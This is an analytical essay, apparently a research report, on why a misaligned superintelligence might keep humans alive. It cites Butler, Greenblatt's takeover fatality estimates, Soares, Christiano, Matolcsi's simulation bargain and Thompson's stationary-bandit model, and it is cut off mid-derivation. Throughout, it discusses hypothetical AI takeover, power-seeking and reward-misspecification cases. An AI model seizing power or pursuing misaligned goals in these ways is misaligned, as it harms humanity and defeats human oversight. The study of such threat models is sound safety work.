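# When a far more powerful AI has its own reasons to keep people alive: where its interests and ours diverge

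## The question and the ideas it rests on

A superintelligence is an artificial system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. None exists yet. Much of the debate concerns whether one would destroy humanity, but it might also keep people alive because it gains something from having them around. In that case, whether people would live and how well they would live are separate questions. The English writer Samuel Butler mistakenly treated them as one in 1863.

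Butler was farming sheep in New Zealand when he wrote to the *Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. His letter of 13 June 1863, *Darwin among the Machines*, applies the theory of evolution to machinery. He argues that machines are improving far faster than animals ever did, so people are building their own successors, and one day man will be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He thinks it "reasonable to suppose that the machines will treat us kindly" (quoted from the reprint in his *Canterbury Pieces*, 1914), because they depend on people as people depend on the lower animals. Machines need people to build, fuel, repair and scrap them, so he concludes that "our interests are inseparable from theirs".

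Butler's letter claims that the machines would want to keep people alive and would treat them kindly, but its argument supports only the first claim. Butler asks the reader to imagine that every animal in Great Britain except man died while the country had no contact with the outside world. The loss of human life would be terrible, and he argues that the machines would suffer in the same way if mankind came to an end. That is a decent reason to think the machines would want people alive. It has no bearing on how they would treat people, since a country that would starve without cattle has a reason to breed them but no particular reason to make them comfortable. Butler's only evidence for kindness is his claim that people treat their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep well on the whole, and that meat-eating has added more to animals' happiness than it has taken away. Much of his case for kindness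 depends on that claim about livestock, which he does not support.

Butler also thinks this reassurance is temporary. Machines will depend on people only until they can reproduce without help, and people are working towards that because it is profitable. The letter ends with a call for "war to the death" against every machine. It is satire, and it is hard to say how much of it Butler believed. In July 1865 he took the opposite side in the same newspaper, calling it a mistake to treat machines as separate beings. He argued that a train or an umbrella is an extra limb of the human body. That is a fair description of a tool, which has no goals of its own, but the question of how machines would treat people arises only for machines that do have goals. The 1863 letter was the first part of *Erewhon* that Butler wrote. In that novel, published in 1872, a nation has destroyed its advanced machinery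 after a scholar persuaded it that the machines would otherwise supplant mankind.

### What people have at stake

In this report, the keeper is the stronger party, which decides whether and how the weaker party lives. The keeper's incentive to sustain is anything it gains, by its own goals, from the weaker party's continued life. Butler's machines have this incentive. To see how much the incentive would protect, we can divide what people have at stake into four interests: survival, population size, welfare, and control over their own lives.

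Survival means only that humanity does not die out, and a few thousand people in one place might be enough for that. Numbers means how many of the billions now alive, and of their descendants, go on living. Welfare is how well their lives go for them. Control is people's power to decide how they live and what becomes of them. An AI that keeps people alive can serve some of these and neglect the rest. If it wanted a sample of the human species for study, it would look after a small group and have no use for anyone else. If it wanted labour, it might keep a great many people at whatever standard of living got the work done. If it was fond of people, it might make everyone comfortable and still decide where they live and whether they have children.

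Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that control is separate from welfare, though easily mistaken for part of it. He borrows his account of freedom from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, for whom one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the stronger party to follow the weaker party's interests as that party judges them. On this account, the ability to interfere is enough, so an owner who never thwarts a dog still dominates it.

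Sparrow argues that even an AI that stepped in only for people's good would leave them unfree. He thinks power is compatible with freedom only where the people under it can contest it and, in the last resort, overthrow it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. He grants that a machine guaranteed never to want to act against people stretches the theory to its limits, but he thinks they would still be unfree. Someone who holds that freedom is just the absence of actual interference would reply that people under such a machine have lost nothing. This disagreement is about what is worth having, so no fact about AI will settle it. It is still a reason to count control separately from welfare, because an AI could look after people very well and leave them no control.

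### Conflict without ill will

A conflict of interest exists when the treatment of people that is best for their keeper differs from the treatment that is best for them. Suppose that people work for a keeper, and that eating more improves their work up to a certain ration. While they are close to starving, a larger ration benefits both them and the keeper. Once output stops rising, more food makes them more comfortable but uses the keeper's resources without increasing output. A keeper that cares only about output will stop increasing the ration at that point or sooner, though the people would still want more. Butler was right that the two sets of interests overlap, but he wrongly assumed that the overlap found when people are badly off continues however well off they become.

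A conflict of interest differs from both hostility and indifference. A hostile agent wants people to suffer or die and would give something up to make that happen. A keeper whose interests conflict with people's need not wish them any harm, just as a landlord who wants higher rents need not wish harm to the tenants. An indifferent agent has no stake in whether people live, so it has no incentive to sustain them. Sparrow recounts Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about such an agent, a machine built to make paperclips that uses human beings as raw material. A keeper, by contrast, can have a very strong incentive to sustain people even when its interests conflict with theirs.

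How long the incentive lasts depends on its type. An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it serves another goal, while a terminal preference is a preference for something for its own sake. An AI with only instrumental reasons will go on supporting people as long as this takes fewer resources than getting the same things from another source. Butler's remark about machines that learn to reproduce describes the moment when replacing people starts to take fewer resources. A terminal preference for human life would not lapse in this way, but it protects only what it specifies. An AI that valued human existence for its own sake might be satisfied with a number or form of human beings that people would reject.

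### Misalignment, and why different agents might want the same things

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend and that people would reject. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, compares several definitions of misalignment, some based on a system's goals and others on its behaviour. He points out that a loose definition includes harmless cases, such as a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea.

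Thorstad describes small experiments that show two well-known routes to misalignment. In the first, developers reward the wrong thing. One program was rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering them. In the second, the program learns the wrong goal even though the reward is right. A program that learned to open chests with keys also picked up the goal of collecting keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that either fault would become catastrophic in a system with a good grasp of human morality. He suggested to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, that every living person be given a tumour in order to cure cancer sooner, and it refused on moral grounds. This shows that the model could recognise the right answer, but it is weak evidence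 of what a far more capable agent would do with the power to act.

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2008. Bostrom gave a standard statement of it in 2012, arguing that some intermediate goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These intermediate goals usually include protecting oneself, improving oneself, acquiring resources, and keeping one's present goals from being changed. *Institutional AI* (2026) gives the extreme case of an agent that cares only about calculating the digits of pi. It would still have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources, because they would let it calculate more digits.

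Thorstad objects that Bostrom's statement moves from what would be useful to agents to what they will do. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He thinks it is an even larger jump to a third claim, that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to treat the matter mathematically, using a model in which most reward functions favour keeping options open. In Thorstad's view, their theorems do not establish the third claim either.

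Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. He finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for almost any goal, but he thinks it may predict little, because one often cannot tell which of an agent's options would give it more power without knowing what the agent wants. He thinks the claim is more informative for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, and a superintelligent keeper is such an agent.

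Instrumental convergence gives the keeper a reason to limit the resources that go to people, even if it bears them no malice. Land, energy and materials used for people are not available for its other goals, and this holds for nearly any goal that more resources would advance. Thorstad's bank robbery example shows what could restrain the keeper. An agent that cares about human welfare among its other goals, as most people care about their neighbours, will not always push for as much as it can get. How people fare therefore depends largely on what the keeper values as an end in itself, and the agents at issue here are misaligned, so people cannot count on their values.

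### Power asymmetry and Minsky's pets

A motive to economise on people matters less if they can resist. Employees can strike, tenants can move out, and voters can remove a government, so the stronger party has to give them more than it otherwise would. Power asymmetry here means a gap so wide that the weaker party cannot punish, escape or replace the stronger. Butler already had this idea when he wrote that if people cannot bring themselves to destroy the machines, that only proves they have raised a race of beings "beyond our power to destroy".

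No AI system is in this position today. Developers can still switch their systems off, retrain them or withdraw them from use, and Thorstad describes superintelligent agents as hypothetical.

The best-known picture of life under a far more powerful AI comes from an article in *Life* magazine about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, on what would follow if computers gained control. People might never get it back, and they would live only as long as the machines put up with them: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Darrach imagines a computer in charge of the economy or of nuclear defence that comes to rate its own efficiency above its ethical instructions, and he says that there need be "no question of computer malice". Minsky adds that people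 couldn't simply switch off a system that runs a country's whole economy, because doing so would be like cutting off the country's food supply. People lose control in Darrach's article because they depend on the machines, whereas in Butler's letter they are protected because the machines depend on them.

It is uncertain whether Minsky said any of this, so it is safest to treat the pets line as something *Life* reported. Muehlhauser (2016), a study of early AI forecasts, collects the complaints against the article. Minsky denied another quotation in it, a prediction of human-level machines within three to eight years, and later called it "made up". The historian Pamela McCorduck reports that he wrote a long rebuttal of quotations attributed to him, and a member of the Shakey team said that many of the direct quotes were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelt the robot's name and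 called Alan Turing "Ronald". Muehlhauser records no denial of the pets line, but in 2016 he was still asking whether anyone had a copy of the rebuttal. The line has also changed in retelling. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* quotes Minsky as saying that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets", and places the remark around 1967.

### Evidence about an agent that does not yet exist

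Nobody can observe a superintelligent AI that keeps people alive for its own reasons, so all the evidence about one is indirect. How useful that evidence is depends on how similar the observed case is to the imagined one.

Informal argument can show that a conclusion does not follow, as with Butler's step from usefulness to kindness, and it can reveal possibilities that people have missed, but it is a poor way to judge how likely they are. We can use formal models to work out exactly when a strong agent that lives off a weak one gains by restraint, for instance how patient it has to be, but the result applies to a real agent only if that agent meets the model's assumptions. Political philosophy can help us decide what would count as a loss, as in Sparrow's case for control, but it does not forecast what will happen.

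History provides real cases to study. Slave owners, landlords and rulers had strong reasons to keep people alive, and we can examine how they acted on those reasons. But they had human sympathies and hatreds, and the people under them could sometimes run away or revolt, so the gap in power was narrower than the one between people and a far more powerful AI. The gap between people and animals is a much closer match, since a hen can neither bargain nor organise. The keepers are still human, though, and a superintelligence need not share their tastes or their pity.

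Tests of present AI systems are the only evidence about AI itself. They can show what goals and habits current training methods produce, including some that developers did not intend. But testers can shut down any system they test, and how a system behaves under that condition may be a poor guide to how it would behave once nobody could stop it.

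## Reasons an AI might keep people alive, and the least that each would pay for

Butler's machines needed people for their labour. Later writers mostly expect a superintelligence to have robots that work better than people, so they have proposed five other reasons it might keep people alive: as insurance against the machines' own failure, to keep the planet habitable, to gain knowledge, out of some slight concern for people, and in exchange for something from somebody else who cares about them.

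Any of these would be an incentive to sustain. To see how much protection each would give, suppose that the AI has only that reason and has better uses for any resources it saves. It would look for the arrangement that gives it what it wants using the fewest resources. People could hope for more only if the AI had another reason to be generous.

The evidence here is informal argument, much of it from posts and comments on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Several writers give probabilities, but these are personal guesses, as they mostly acknowledge.

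### Insurance against the machines' own failure

An AI that has no use for people today still has some reason to put off killing them, because it may be unable to bring them back. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, 2023), a letter to a future AI, begins by arguing that an AI which sees no benefit in people now may discover one later. James Miller, an economist at Smith College, wrote it with Roman Yampolskiy, Olle Häggström and others.

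The most obvious such benefit is repair. Machines with the same design can have the same faults, so a software error or a solar storm might stop all of them at once but leave people unharmed. People could then restart the machines or look after them until they recovered. *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, another letter to an AI, extends the idea to errors in reasoning, suggesting that people might notice a superintelligence's blind spots.

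Suppose the AI thinks there is a probability *p* that it will one day need people, and that having them then would be worth *B*. Keeping people alive is worthwhile as long as *p* × *B* is more than the value of the resources this takes. *B* might be as much as the value of everything the AI has, so even a one-in-a-million chance of needing people could be enough.

But the AI could get the same protection against a shared fault from a second set of machines with a different design and in a different place, and they would need no food or air. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this point about anything that people might supply. He argues that a capable enough AI would take people apart once it could turn their atoms into a better trading partner. He compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the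 car arrived. The horses that remain are there because some people like having them around.

Soares adds that people are a danger as well as a safeguard. Having built one superintelligence, they could build another that might threaten the first. He thinks it would be easier to kill people than to watch them closely enough to prevent this. A commenter on his post disagreed, arguing that several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with the person's own body. If that is right, the AI can spare the energy to keep people alive, but it would keep them under guard, and they would lose control over their own lives.

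The AI therefore needs a caretaker crew of healthy, technically trained people, numerous enough to pass their skills on from one generation to the next. A few thousand might be enough. They would need to know enough to restart the machines, without being free to build a rival. If the AI had a simple, dependable device for raising people from frozen embryos and educating them, it could do without living people until it needed them. Miller's letter drew a reply with the same title, *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, and a subtitle about reasons *not* to preserve humanity. The reply concedes that some of the arguments for preservation are valid, but only as reasons to keep "some humans around", far fewer than are alive now.

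### A planet cool enough for machines

The British scientist James Lovelock proposed the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that living things help to keep the Earth fit for life. In *Novacene* (2019) he predicted that machines would come to think thousands of times faster than people and would regard them much as people regard plants. But he thought the machines would share our interest in keeping the Earth cool, because the Sun is slowly growing hotter and an overheated Earth would be bad for both electronic and organic life. Plants, algae and other organisms help to cool the planet, partly by taking carbon dioxide out of the air, so the machines would want to keep the living world going. Lovelock thought this made a war of extermination against people unlikely.

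Lovelock's argument gives the machines a reason to keep a biosphere. People are a very small part of the biosphere, and at present they are warming the planet. Forests and algae would cool it at least as well without people, so an AI with only this reason could let humanity die out and lose nothing.

Even the biosphere is safe only if the machines mean to stay on the Earth's surface and have no easier way to cool it. A superintelligence might put a sunshade in space or move its equipment off the planet. Soares expects it to treat living things as fuel, and points out that they would freeze if it built a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors around the Sun that captures its light. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, considers the opposite danger, that rapid industrial growth by AIs would boil the oceans. An AI willing to do that would have little need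 for a cool planet. Lovelock's reason might hold for weaker machines that still have to live on the Earth's surface, but it probably fails for a superintelligence.

### People as a source of knowledge

When Elon Musk launched his AI company xAI in July 2023, he suggested that an AI built to understand the universe would be on humanity's side, because a universe with people is much more interesting than one without them. This is a reasonable claim about curiosity. As far as anyone knows, civilisations are rare, and an AI that wanted to understand how minds or societies work would lose a great deal of evidence by killing the only examples it had.

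But an AI that kept people alive to study them would not need all eight billion. A random sample of about 9,600 people is enough to estimate how common a trait is to within one percentage point, with 95 percent confidence, and that number is almost the same whether the population is ten million or eight billion. Studying rare traits, or events like elections and financial crises, would take more people, but the AI would decide how much it wanted to know.

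Curiosity does not favour people's welfare either. An AI might learn a lot from watching a famine, or from experiments that no ethics committee would allow. The physicist Max Tegmark describes a mild version of this in *Life 3.0* (2017) as the "zookeeper" scenario, in which an AI with complete power keeps some people alive, and they are unhappy at being treated like zoo animals. They may be well fed, but they have no say in what happens to them.

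Some people also argue that AI will always need fresh data from humans, citing research on "model collapse". Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported the main experiments in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They trained a language model on text, used it to generate more text, trained the next model on that output, and repeated the process. Rare material disappeared first, and the output eventually stopped making sense. One passage began with medieval church architecture and by the ninth generation had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

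Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that this happens when each new batch of artificial data replaces the earlier data. When they kept the original data and added the artificial data to it, the models did not collapse. They proved that a simple linear model's error then stays below a fixed limit, however many generations follow. An AI could therefore avoid the problem with an archive of what people have already written, which it would have anyway. It could also observe the world itself, which the models in these experiments could not do.

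An AI that keeps people alive to study them would need only an archive and a few thousand people. Its incentive also weakens as the study goes on. Once the AI can predict people well enough for its purposes, or can simulate them, it has little left to learn from keeping them.

### Slight concern for people

None of the reasons so far requires the AI to care about people. Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has tried to work out how much an AI would do for people if it cared about them only very slightly.

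Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power. If they have no reason at all to keep people alive, he thinks everyone dies, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But he also estimates that saving everyone would reduce the resources the AIs end up with by well under a billionth. Most of what an AI could eventually own lies in other galaxies, and because the universe is expanding, some of those galaxies pass out of reach while the AI delays setting out. Keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, which hardly matters in an expansion that goes on for billions of years.

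The share of its resources that the AI would use depends on what it preserves. Keeping the Earth in good condition would take the most, though he thinks even this would probably take less than a billionth. Keeping people physically alive somewhere would take less. Keeping them as uploads, which means scanning their brains and running them as software, would take the least, perhaps about a trillionth or even less.

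An AI that wants people to be alive but doesn't care how they live gains nothing by preserving rivers, forests and weather. It could move everyone into sealed shelters and then boil the oceans. Greenblatt says an extremely small motivation to keep people alive would not necessarily prevent this. If the AI cared even less, or did not mind what people were made of, it could upload them. Many people would regard that as death, and Greenblatt counts it as death if the person would object to it on reflection.

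The shelter need not be permanent. In later discussion, Greenblatt pointed out that nearly all of the AI's loss comes from the delay at the beginning, and that a patient AI would lose very little by giving people a whole star some decades later. The AI would still need a motive for that generosity, and merely wanting people not to die does not provide one.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about 50 percent of the people then living would die, on average over the ways the takeover might go, and that human extinction would be about 25 percent likely. Extinction here means that the takeover leaves no human alive anywhere in the universe within 300 years. He counts it as death if an AI changes people against their will so thoroughly that they are no longer recognisably themselves.

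He builds the totals from three causes of death, of which industrial expansion is the largest. He thinks it about 85 percent likely that the AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, either because they cared or because somebody paid them. He allows a 20 percent chance that a small motivation would not be enough. The AIs might be so impatient that even a month's delay seemed a large loss. They might be racing one another, so that any AI that stopped to look after people would lose a large share of the resources. Or they might never act on the motivation, as human organisations rarely act on very small priorities unrelated to their main work.

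Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives about a 70 percent chance that people survive the expansion. He raises this a little because there is perhaps a 30 percent chance that the motivation is large (more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources) and because some AIs may not want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a high proportion of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

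The AIs might also want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to killing them. Greenblatt gives this an 8 percent chance of causing many deaths and a 4 percent chance of causing extinction. Finally, killing people may help the AIs take or keep power. If industrial expansion has not caused extinction, he expects the takeover to kill about 25 percent of people on average, with a 5 percent chance that it kills everyone. The three figures for extinction add up to roughly 25 percent. In the remaining 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die, which adds about 25 points and brings the total expected share of people killed to about 50 percent.

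Greenblatt describes the essay as "pretty low-effort notes". In the discussion under Soares's post, he first gave a 50 percent chance that the AI would kill more than 99 percent of people after a takeover, and later cut that to about 20 percent. The notes' conclusion depends most on the 85 percent figure, which is also the hardest to check. One commenter on Redwood Research's notes would not go above 10 to 15 percent for the chance that AIs would care even a little, and neither he nor Greenblatt has much more than intuition to support his figure. With 15 percent in place of 85, Greenblatt's first multiplication gives 12 percent instead of about 70, so industrial expansion would kill most people in nearly nine takeovers out of ten.

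### Whether caring a little means paying a little

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that Soares runs, accepts that an AI would give up very little by sparing the Earth. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he calculates that the Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. An AI that built a Dyson sphere and left a hole in it for the Earth would lose that fraction of the Sun's energy. He compares this to asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would not hand it over unless he got something he wanted in return.

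The comparison works well against the claim Yudkowsky wrote it to refute, that a misaligned AI would leave people alone simply because the solar system is so large. It does not show that an AI would have no concern for people, which he says needs a different and longer argument. He also gives a figure for the least that people need, which is 800 gigawatts for eight billion human bodies at about 100 watts each. That is a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth, but it covers only the energy their bodies burn. An AI could supply this energy to everyone now alive and still give them a life that hardly any of them would choose.

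Soares's post is about an AI that is completely indifferent to people. He thinks such an AI would kill them for energy and materials, and to stop them building a rival. He also thinks that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it fully. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied under the post that Soares had passed over the question that matters most. He argued that killing people would gain the AI something like one part in a billion to one part in a trillion of its resources, so even a tiny preference one way or the other would outweigh the gain.

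Christiano thinks tiny preferences are common. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend far more than that to preserve the environment, avoid killing strangers, or respect gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, and he knows of no believable account of AI psychology that would let us be confident an AI would not care at all about the civilisation that created it. He doesn't find this very comforting, since he still puts the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths at around 50 percent. He thinks the most likely cause is conflict between powerful AIs, each of which may have to grow quickly or seize resources from people to win.

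Soares answered that it was moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans". He expects such an AI to build an improved imitation of people, and he counts that as killing them. He says people might do much the same to nature if they could preserve it in a form where wild animals no longer suffered. Christiano has replied elsewhere that when people try to help a creature and find that it hates the help, they normally try something else. That is true of most people, but whether it would be true of an AI depends on what the AI cares about. An AI that cared about what people themselves want would not replace them with imitations, but one that liked some human quality might.

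A separate objection applies even if the AI cares a little about the people who actually exist. Suppose it must give up one galaxy out of a billion to save them. That is a tiny share of its wealth, but a galaxy has a hundred billion stars or so, and an AI that cares only slightly about people might prefer to keep it. One reader of Greenblatt's notes offered an analogy: someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than devoting one percent of the pantry to apples.

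Let *h* be the value that the AI puts on people's survival, and *g* the value that it could get from the resources it would have to give up to keep them alive. If the AI simply adds up value, it saves people only when *h* is greater than *g*, however much else it owns. The billionths and trillionths matter instead for an agent that will spend some small share of its wealth on people however rich it becomes, or one that gets less and less value from each additional galaxy.

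Greenblatt answered that he did mean an AI that would actually make small sacrifices in the decisions it faces. He thinks this is a natural way to care. He says even fairly strict utilitarians probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. But he accepts that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter in the universe would not spare people.

Keeping people alive would take so few of a powerful AI's resources that a slight concern of a certain kind would be enough. This is only partly reassuring, because it remains unclear how likely an AI is to have that kind of concern. The possibility is not far-fetched, since humans have such concern and present AI systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

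### Payment from somebody else

An AI that didn't care about people might still keep them if somebody paid it to. In the simplest case, the buyer would be an alien civilisation that the AI met as it spread through space. Soares agrees that an AI might plausibly save people's brain states and sell them to aliens, who might then put us in a zoo. The AI would not have to keep anybody alive in the meantime. It could scan people's brains, kill them and store the scans until a buyer turned up, even if that took a billion years.

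The aliens would have to want humans in particular, so much that a trillion happy beings of some other kind could not make up for the loss of humanity. The commenter who doubted Greenblatt's 85 percent thinks this is unlikely, and gives the alien routes 5 to 10 percent combined.

"Acausal trade" is supposed to allow two parties to benefit each other even though they can never communicate. Imagine two farmers who live on either side of a mountain range, with no way to cross it or send anything over it. Each has found the other's lost brother, and both know this. Each also knows that the other reasons just as he does, so if he decides to feed the man he found, he can expect that the other farmer has decided the same. Supporters of acausal trade think this gives him a reason to feed the man. Others reply that it cannot, because nothing he does will affect what happens to his own brother.

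The idea is easier to follow when it involves simulations. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi (2024) supposes that in some possible futures humanity builds a safe superintelligence and goes on to control a large part of the universe. Matolcsi proposes that people in those futures should run many simulations of societies that are about to build advanced AI, realistic enough that an AI which had only just taken over could not tell whether it was in one.

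If an AI took over in a simulation, spared the people there, and changed its own code so that it would leave them free on Earth for at least a billion years, the simulators would reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harmed the people, the best it could expect would be a server to run on. An AI that took over in our world would have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations.

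An AI that spares people loses one planet if the world is real and gains ten if the world is one of Matolcsi's simulations. An AI that just wants as much matter as possible should therefore spare them if it thinks the chance that it is in such a simulation is more than one in eleven. Matolcsi thinks the chance is much higher, because the simulations would outnumber the real cases. He expects the bargain to work even better on an AI with a limited aim, such as its own survival, since it has little use for one more planet and a lot to lose if somebody can switch it off.

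Soares disagrees. He sees no particular reason for an AI to think that its simulators, if it has any, would reward it for being nice to people. He also suspects that futures in which humanity succeeds may be extremely rare. If success depended on 75 even chances all going the right way, there would be roughly 4 × 10²² failures for every success, and the survivors could hardly trade for a single star on behalf of everyone who had failed. They might also want their planets for something else. Matolcsi replies that he doubts our fate is nearly that settled, and that some people would certainly make the trade, as he intends to.

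If the bargain works, people get what the buyers asked for. Matolcsi would pay ten planets if the AI left people alone, with a deduction for those it killed during the takeover. He would pay two if it permanently left some human population alive in freedom, and the same for uploads if he was satisfied that their experience was like that of living people. An AI that could not easily take power without mass killing might therefore save a small group and settle for two planets. This incentive has one advantage over the others, which is that a buyer who cares about people's freedom or comfort can make it a condition of payment, though a buyer who collected species would set different conditions.

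### Letters to a future AI

Some people have put these reasons to the AI in writing. Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021) is addressed mainly to an unfriendly AI. According to its abstract, it aims to persuade even a paperclip maximiser to preserve human lives and to use a very small part of its resources to imitate a benevolent AI. Turchin combines several independent arguments, so the AI need not accept all of them. One is that the AI might be in a simulation. proto.life's *5 ways to save humanity from a malicious AI* (2021) quotes the question of how the AI can be certain that people are not watching it to test its benevolence.

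Miller says in *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* that our best chance of survival depends on unaligned AIs seeing some practical benefit in preserving humanity and in sharing a small part of the universe's resources with us. He cautiously puts the chance of survival at 10 to 40 percent.

A superintelligence could presumably think of the arguments without the letters, but it would find it harder to predict what people would do in return. Matolcsi gives this as his main reason for publishing. An AI that reads his post has some evidence that people would run the simulations and give what they promised. A letter about insurance or curiosity offers no such evidence, because it contains no promise.

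The letters' arguments also don't support all of their requests. A commenter on *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* had "a disturbing feeling" that it reduces the risk of extinction but increases the risk of suffering on a vast scale. He was not sure that any of its reasons would encourage an AI to maintain lives worth living. A later letter, *Epistle to the Successor*, includes a plea to spare humanity and to do nothing that endangers the ecological conditions people need. A post introducing it, *Epistle to the Successors*, explains that the earlier letter's talk of killing humans seemed too narrow, so the new one also covers totalitarian dystopias and the rest of the ecosystem.

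That is a better list of requests. But if an AI wants a caretaker crew, reading about dystopia doesn't change what it would use the crew for.

### What each reason would buy

An AI might have several of these reasons at once, but the additional reasons might not help people much, because keeping the same small group alive could satisfy most of them. A few thousand people under guard could act as caretakers, take part in studies and satisfy a weak preference that humans exist. The table compares the least that each reason would require on its own with people's four interests: survival, numbers, welfare and control.

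| Reason | Cheapest arrangement | Interests left unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | A few thousand trained people under guard, or frozen embryos and a device for raising them | Numbers, control, and any welfare beyond what keeps the crew fit for work; with embryos alone, all four |
| A habitable planet | Forests and algae without people, or a sunshade | All four |
| Knowledge | An archive, and a few thousand people to study until the AI has learned enough | Numbers, welfare and control; survival as well once the study ends |
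| Slight concern | People in shelters on a ruined planet, or uploads | Control, and welfare above a bare minimum; numbers as well if the AI cares only that the species exists; with uploads, survival too for anyone who regards uploading as death |
| Payment by others | Whatever the buyer will accept, from stored brain scans to a small free population | With stored scans, all four; with a small free population, numbers, and any welfare the buyer has not asked for |

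## Formal models of a strong agent that lives off a weak one

The table above leaves out human labour, the reason Butler relied on, because robots might do the work better. But economists have a theory of how much human work a powerful agent would take if that work were still worth taking. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) applies that theory to AI. An earlier version was circulating by November 2025, when the economist Tyler Cowen posted its abstract on Marginal Revolution (*Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence*, 2025) and complained that people who predict AI doom were still failing to produce formal models of it.

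Thompson imagines an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc, which people own, and it can either buy the zinc or take it. He works out which it would do in four situations, each meant to be worse for people than the last. He concludes that the AI would plunder people without limit only if they could not punish it, they could not escape it, and it cared little about the future.

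### Punishment and escape

In the mildest situation, a government can still punish the AI, for instance by fining it, limiting its electricity or cutting off its internet access. The AI gains most by stealing zinc without being punished, less by buying it, and least by stealing it and being punished. It therefore buys zinc whenever it expects people to punish theft. People will do that only if the theft harms them more than carrying out the punishment would, so the AI can safely steal small amounts. Thompson accepts this and compares it to the crime that every society tolerates because stopping all of it would be too expensive.

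But this game has only one round. An AI that stole a little every week might become so strong that people could no longer punish it without too much harm to themselves, even though no single theft had been worth acting on.

Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong for any government to punish, but that equally strong AIs control nearby territory. People can respond to theft by moving some of their zinc production to a rival's territory. An AI that takes everything drives people away and collects less in every later year. If it takes only part of the zinc, which Thompson calls skimming, people stay. The idea resembles Charles Tiebout's 1956 theory of local government, in which residents limit what a town can charge them because they can move to another.

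This works only if a rival would take less. Thompson suggests that a rival might need less zinc, be more benevolent, or be better suited to stealing than to other work. None of these is guaranteed, and rivals that were copies of one system might all want the same amount. The AI also has to let people leave, and if it can seize all their zinc, it can probably close the border too.

### A monopolist that taxes

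Even if people have nowhere to go, an AI might still hold back. The argument for this comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who had read about Feng Yu-hsiang, a warlord in 1920s China. Feng taxed the people in his territory heavily, year after year, yet most of them apparently still preferred him to roving bandits, who robbed people and left.

Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, uses bandits' incentives to explain why victims would prefer a bandit who stays to one who moves on. A roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, since he won't be there to collect next year. A stationary bandit, who settles down and keeps other thieves out, does better by taking only part of what people make, because that leaves them a reason to make more. He also gains by preventing murder, since every subject is a source of tax. Olson calls this stake in his subjects' total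 output an encompassing interest. He compares the stationary bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, and thinks it misleading to compare him to a wolf.

Thompson's monopolist AI is a stationary bandit, and he uses a discount factor, δ, to work out when it would tax people instead of plundering them. This is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the AI values a gain next year relative to the same gain now. Let *S* be what the AI gets in the first year if it takes everything. Let *T* be what it gets every year from a tax. Let *s* be what it can take in each later year after plundering has left people with less reason, or less equipment, to produce. *S* is larger than *T*, which is larger than *s*.

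A gain of 1 every year for ever, starting now, is worth 1 + δ + δ² and so on, which adds up to 1 / (1 − δ). The AI therefore does at least as well by taxing if

*T* / (1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s* / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*).

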